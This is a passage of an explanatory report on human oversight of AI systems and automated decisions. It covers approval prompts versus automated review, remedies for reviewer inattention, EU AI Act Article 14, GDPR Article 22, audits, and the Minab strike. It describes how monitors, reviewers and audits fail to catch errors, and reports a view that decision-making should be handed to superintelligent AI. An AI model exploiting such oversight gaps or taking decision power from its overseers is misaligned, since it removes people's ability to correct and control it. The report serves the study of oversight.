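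Automated review may also shift reviewing work to a later stage. Among Anthropic's business customers, users of the automated mode produce about 25% more pull requests, which someone then has to review. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A person who reviews only those changes has more time for each but has seen less of what the agent did beforehand, much like the plant operators Bainbridge described.

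### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding first, or a forced delay | Accepting an answer without thinking | Less over-reliance in one experiment, but little or no benefit in two later ones | Time, and more rejection of good advice |
| Making errors easy to see | Checks that take too much effort | Good in hard mazes, where every error was visible | A special display for each kind of error |
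| Planting errors | Unnoticed lapses in attention | Useful for measuring detection, mixed for improving it | Review time, more false alarms, and keeping the tests realistic and harmless |
| Asking less often | Fatigue | A simulation with an assumed fatigue curve | Some dangerous actions run without review |
| Rules set in advance | Too many separate decisions | Fewer prompts but weaker protection in one experiment | Time to write rules, which often only postpone the decision |
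| Reviewing plans | Requests that users don't understand | Users reject more plans, but this may not mean they catch more dangers | Dangerous details may not appear in the plan |
| Reversible actions | Harm from errors that reviewers miss | No direct test | Setting up safeguards, which can't undo every kind of harm |
| Statistical limit on harm | A badly chosen threshold for caution | A proof, and tests that came close to their targets | Fewer tasks solved, and someone must observe the harm |
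| Automated review | Inattentive or overloaded reviewers | Far more dangerous commands blocked in one experiment, and a field comparison that selection may explain | Errors the classifier misses, and people who see less of the agent's work |

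## Do rules that require human approval keep people in control?

Anthropic has replaced many approval prompts with an automated check, but European law still relies on human reviewers. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts important decisions made by a machine alone. It is easier for a law to require human review than to ensure that reviewers notice mistakes.

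### What Article 14 requires

An AI system counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if it serves a listed purpose in an area such as education, asylum or criminal proceedings. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider (the company that supplies the system) must enable the people who oversee it to:

1. understand its abilities and limits, and detect when it malfunctions
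2. remain aware that they may rely on it too much, which the text calls "automation bias"
3. interpret its output correctly
4. ignore, override or reverse its output
5. bring it to a safe stop.

Most of the items on this list give overseers knowledge and power. Only the second is about their tendency to stop checking, and it requires no more than awareness of that tendency.

These duties do not apply yet. Most of the Act took effect on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Parliament and the Council of the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The rules were postponed partly because technical standards were late. Systems that meet these standards are presumed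 to comply with the Act's requirements, but by October only one standard, on quality management, had appeared.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and they doubt that awareness of it is enough. Skitka's experiment partly supports them, since teaching students about the bias helped them resist the aid's bad advice but didn't help them catch what it missed.

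Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the duty to make overseers aware of the bias shouldn't fall on the provider alone, because the bias arises at the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A provider can put a warning in the manual, but it doesn't decide how many cases each reviewer handles in a day. The deployer must choose overseers with the necessary skills, but Article 14 does not make it responsible for their awareness of the bias. They want the coming standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, and to hold both providers and deployers accountable.

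Enforcement will be difficult too. To prove that a reviewer was biased in a particular case, a regulator would have to know the right decision, and for many cases nobody does. Planted errors could show that a company's reviewers miss too much in general, but Article 14 does not explicitly require companies to measure this.

The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If two people each wrongly confirm 30% of false matches, both will confirm only 9% if their mistakes are unrelated, but still 30% if the same lookalikes fool them both. EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

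### When is a score already the decision?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, there must be safeguards, including the right to have a human intervene, to give one's own side and to contest the decision.

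A company could try to avoid all this by having an employee sign off on whatever the machine recommends. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a similar arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sells these scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known as OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

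The CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision, because lenders drew "strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. If the bank's refusal had been the only decision that counted, OQ would have had no right to learn the score's logic from SCHUFA, and the bank generally couldn't have told her because it didn't know. The CJEU also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody complains.

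The Court did not say how much influence is too much. A high rate of agreement doesn't show that the score has too much influence, since a careful loan officer would also agree with a very accurate score nearly every time. A bank could learn more by putting deliberately wrong scores into some test files and seeing what its officers do. If they refuse most of the creditworthy applicants who were given a bad score, the score in effect determines the decision.

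The EDPS suggests that deployers should presume a system is automated whenever its operators rely heavily on its recommendations, although its paper does not offer a legal interpretation. One of its examples is a tool that Durham police introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. That alone doesn't prove automation bias, because officers might often have reached the same conclusion themselves.

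Article 22 may change. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that a European Commission proposal would move the article away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. The network later reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft compromise among member states had dropped this change. On 21 October, the Council announced its position on the wider reform in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that the Council still had to negotiate with the Parliament.

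### Do oversight rules excuse bad systems?

The EDPS warns against treating human review as a safety net for a defective algorithm, because an organisation that expects reviewers to catch errors may test the system less thoroughly. The EDPS also challenges the assumption that reviewers will correct unfair recommendations. In a study by the EU's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals took part in experiments on hiring and lending. Some of them saw recommendations from an AI system, either a version designed to reduce bias or one that was not. The professionals showed no preference for the fair recommendations and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

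Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people are unable to do what the policies ask of them. The policies therefore make flawed algorithms look acceptable without fixing them, and give the public a false sense of security. They also help agencies and their suppliers avoid accountability, because they can blame the reviewer for not catching a mistake.

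A rule that requires human approval could harm the people it is meant to protect if it leads an agency to adopt a less accurate algorithm. Suppose caseworkers at a benefits agency decide 4% of cases wrongly. An algorithm would get 6% wrong, so the agency wouldn't use it alone, but it adopts the algorithm because it expects reviewers to catch most of the errors. If they catch only a quarter, 4.5% of decisions are still wrong. The reviewers have reduced the algorithm's errors, but claimants are worse off than when caseworkers made the decisions.

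Green proposes shifting the burden from individual reviewers to institutions, in two stages. An agency must first justify using an algorithm for the decision and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public must then have a chance to review that justification and evidence through a democratic process, and the agency can adopt the algorithm only if it wins approval. In the example, the first stage would require the agency to test its reviewers on cases with known answers, and it would find that they catch only a quarter of the errors. Anthropic would also have had trouble showing that its approval prompts work, since testers approved most of the dangerous commands.

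The evidence would need regular updating, because reviewers change with practice, as DeepMind's raters did. A strict version of the test could also block a good algorithm. If the algorithm in the example got only 2% of cases wrong, claimants would benefit from it even if the reviewers caught none of the errors. In that case, the agency should defend the algorithm on its own record, without relying on the reviewers.

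### What can a human reviewer add?

People do correct some errors, as DeepMind's raters did on the sentences where the AI was least confident. This hardly counts against Green's proposal, because DeepMind's researchers measured the benefit of human review before recommending it.

A second reply is that a person can give reasons and listen to an answer. Suppose a bank's system confuses a loan applicant with someone who has the same name. An officer who skims hundreds of files will probably miss the mistake. If the applicant can appeal, she can tell the officer that the system has the wrong person, and he only has to check that one fact. Like an alarm, an appeal points the reviewer to a possible error, and it comes from someone with a strong interest in the outcome.

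In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) criticises research on human oversight for concentrating on the professional who operates the system. Ji thinks it matters more whether the person affected can understand, question and reshape the decision. Article 22 protects this person more directly than Article 14 does. But to appeal, people must know about the decision, understand enough of it to object, and have the time to do so. The reviewer also needs access to the facts, which the banks that used SCHUFA's scores generally lacked. An appeal also comes too late if the harm is irreversible.

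The third reply is that somebody has to be responsible, and a machine can't be. An official who must sign a decision may take more care over it, and the public knows whom to question. But the official may have had little influence over the result.

### Who gets the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The EDPS also quotes Elish as saying that operators fail because they have to jump into an emergency at the last minute, which people do not do well.

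The crash in Tempe is an example. Federal investigators found fault with both the operator and Uber. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber, but they charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She shared the blame, but punishing her did nothing about the conditions that made inattention likely, which only Uber could have changed.

Rules that require human approval can make this problem worse if they make someone responsible without giving them enough time, information or authority. A fairer rule would divide responsibility according to what each party could have changed. For example, the reviewer would be responsible for ignoring a clear warning, but the employer would be responsible if the workload left no time to read it.

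### The strike on a school in Minab

Human approval matters most when nobody can undo the decision. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

Much less is established about why it happened. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) describes press reports, citing US officials, that attribute it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so there was no official public account of what the people who approved the strike had seen or what part Maven had played.

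Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, 2026, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. He also said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*).

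These statements could all be true. Software can work as designed and still present old information, and a person can make the final decision by approving what the software presents. The explanations in the press point to different failures. If the intelligence was outdated, even a careful reviewer might have approved the strike. If somebody ignored a warning, the information was available but did not change the outcome. Over-reliance would mean that reviewers could have found the mistake but trusted the system instead.

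The pace of the strikes doesn't show which explanation is right either. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, which would leave a single reviewer almost no time. Fifty teams working in parallel would have had up to 72 minutes per target, and planners may have prepared many targets well in advance. To tell the explanations apart, investigators would need to know how old the images were, how long the reviewers looked at them, who received the warnings, and how often reviewers had rejected Maven's other suggestions. Without such records, investigators can't judge how well anyone carried out the procedure in which "a human makes the final decision."

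### Setting the standard and auditing the results

If AI systems take over most reviewing, people could still decide what counts as a good result, check a sample of decisions and withdraw a system that does badly. Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe a similar division of work for training AI systems through debate.

This arguably still counts as control because people set the standard. A parliament controls taxation even though officials calculate each tax bill. Similarly, an engineering team could decide which faults are unacceptable, how many minor ones it will tolerate and when the AI must stop, then leave the individual reviews to the AI. Approving decisions one by one may give people less control than setting the standard if they approve nearly everything.

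Auditing is also much more practical than approval when a system makes many decisions. Suppose auditors check 3,000 random decisions and find 30 errors. The true error rate is then probably between 0.7% and 1.4%, whether the system made a hundred thousand decisions or a hundred million. Approving every decision would take a thousand times as much work for a hundred million decisions as for a hundred thousand.

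But this works only for errors that are common enough to appear in the sample and obvious enough for the auditors to recognise. If one decision in 10,000 is disastrous, a sample of 3,000 has only a 26% chance of including one. And if the auditors catch only 31% of errors, as did the workers who checked emissions figures against a rule, a true error rate of 1% will look like 0.3%. Planted errors can help correct the estimate, but only for the kinds of error that somebody has thought to plant.

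A more serious objection is that overseers may make the same mistakes as the model they oversee. A model trained on human judgements can learn people's mistakes along with their standards. Auditors who check its decisions against their own judgement will then mark a shared mistake as correct. Adding an AI auditor may not help if it learned from similar data. The best protection is evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's approval, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan or a program crashed. Even this evidence is incomplete, because a bank never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

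Auditors could also lose the skill to audit. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece, suggests that a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing any may get worse at noticing what a contract has left out. It argues that better AI can therefore weaken oversight, and recommends regular practice without AI, much as pilots must sometimes fly without autopilot. The mixed evidence from colonoscopy suggests that this loss of skill is plausible but not inevitable.

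Results can improve even when oversight gets weaker, if the system makes fewer errors. If a system is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers miss 10% of its errors, 1% of final decisions are wrong. If a better system is wrong 1% of the time and reviewers miss 80% of its errors, 0.8% are wrong. The public is slightly better off, but it now depends on the system staying accurate. If the system's error rate returned to 10% and reviewers still missed 80% of errors, 8% of final decisions would be wrong and few people would notice.

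People who set standards also need to be able to act on what an audit finds. A software company that leaves most of its code review to AI can switch the AI reviewer off, but it may no longer have enough people to do the work. To keep control, the company would have to pay for human reviewers or accept a slower pace before anything had gone wrong.

In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about how much decision-making people should hand to AI. *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Axios, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Amodei about handing life-critical decisions to AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.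 Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

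Amodei's distinction is useful because nobody wants to approve every turn, and a passenger who chooses the destination is still in charge. But many small tasks can add up to something like government. Calculating one person's credit score is a task, yet when nearly every bank follows these scores, they determine who can borrow, even though no legislature or bank decided that they should.
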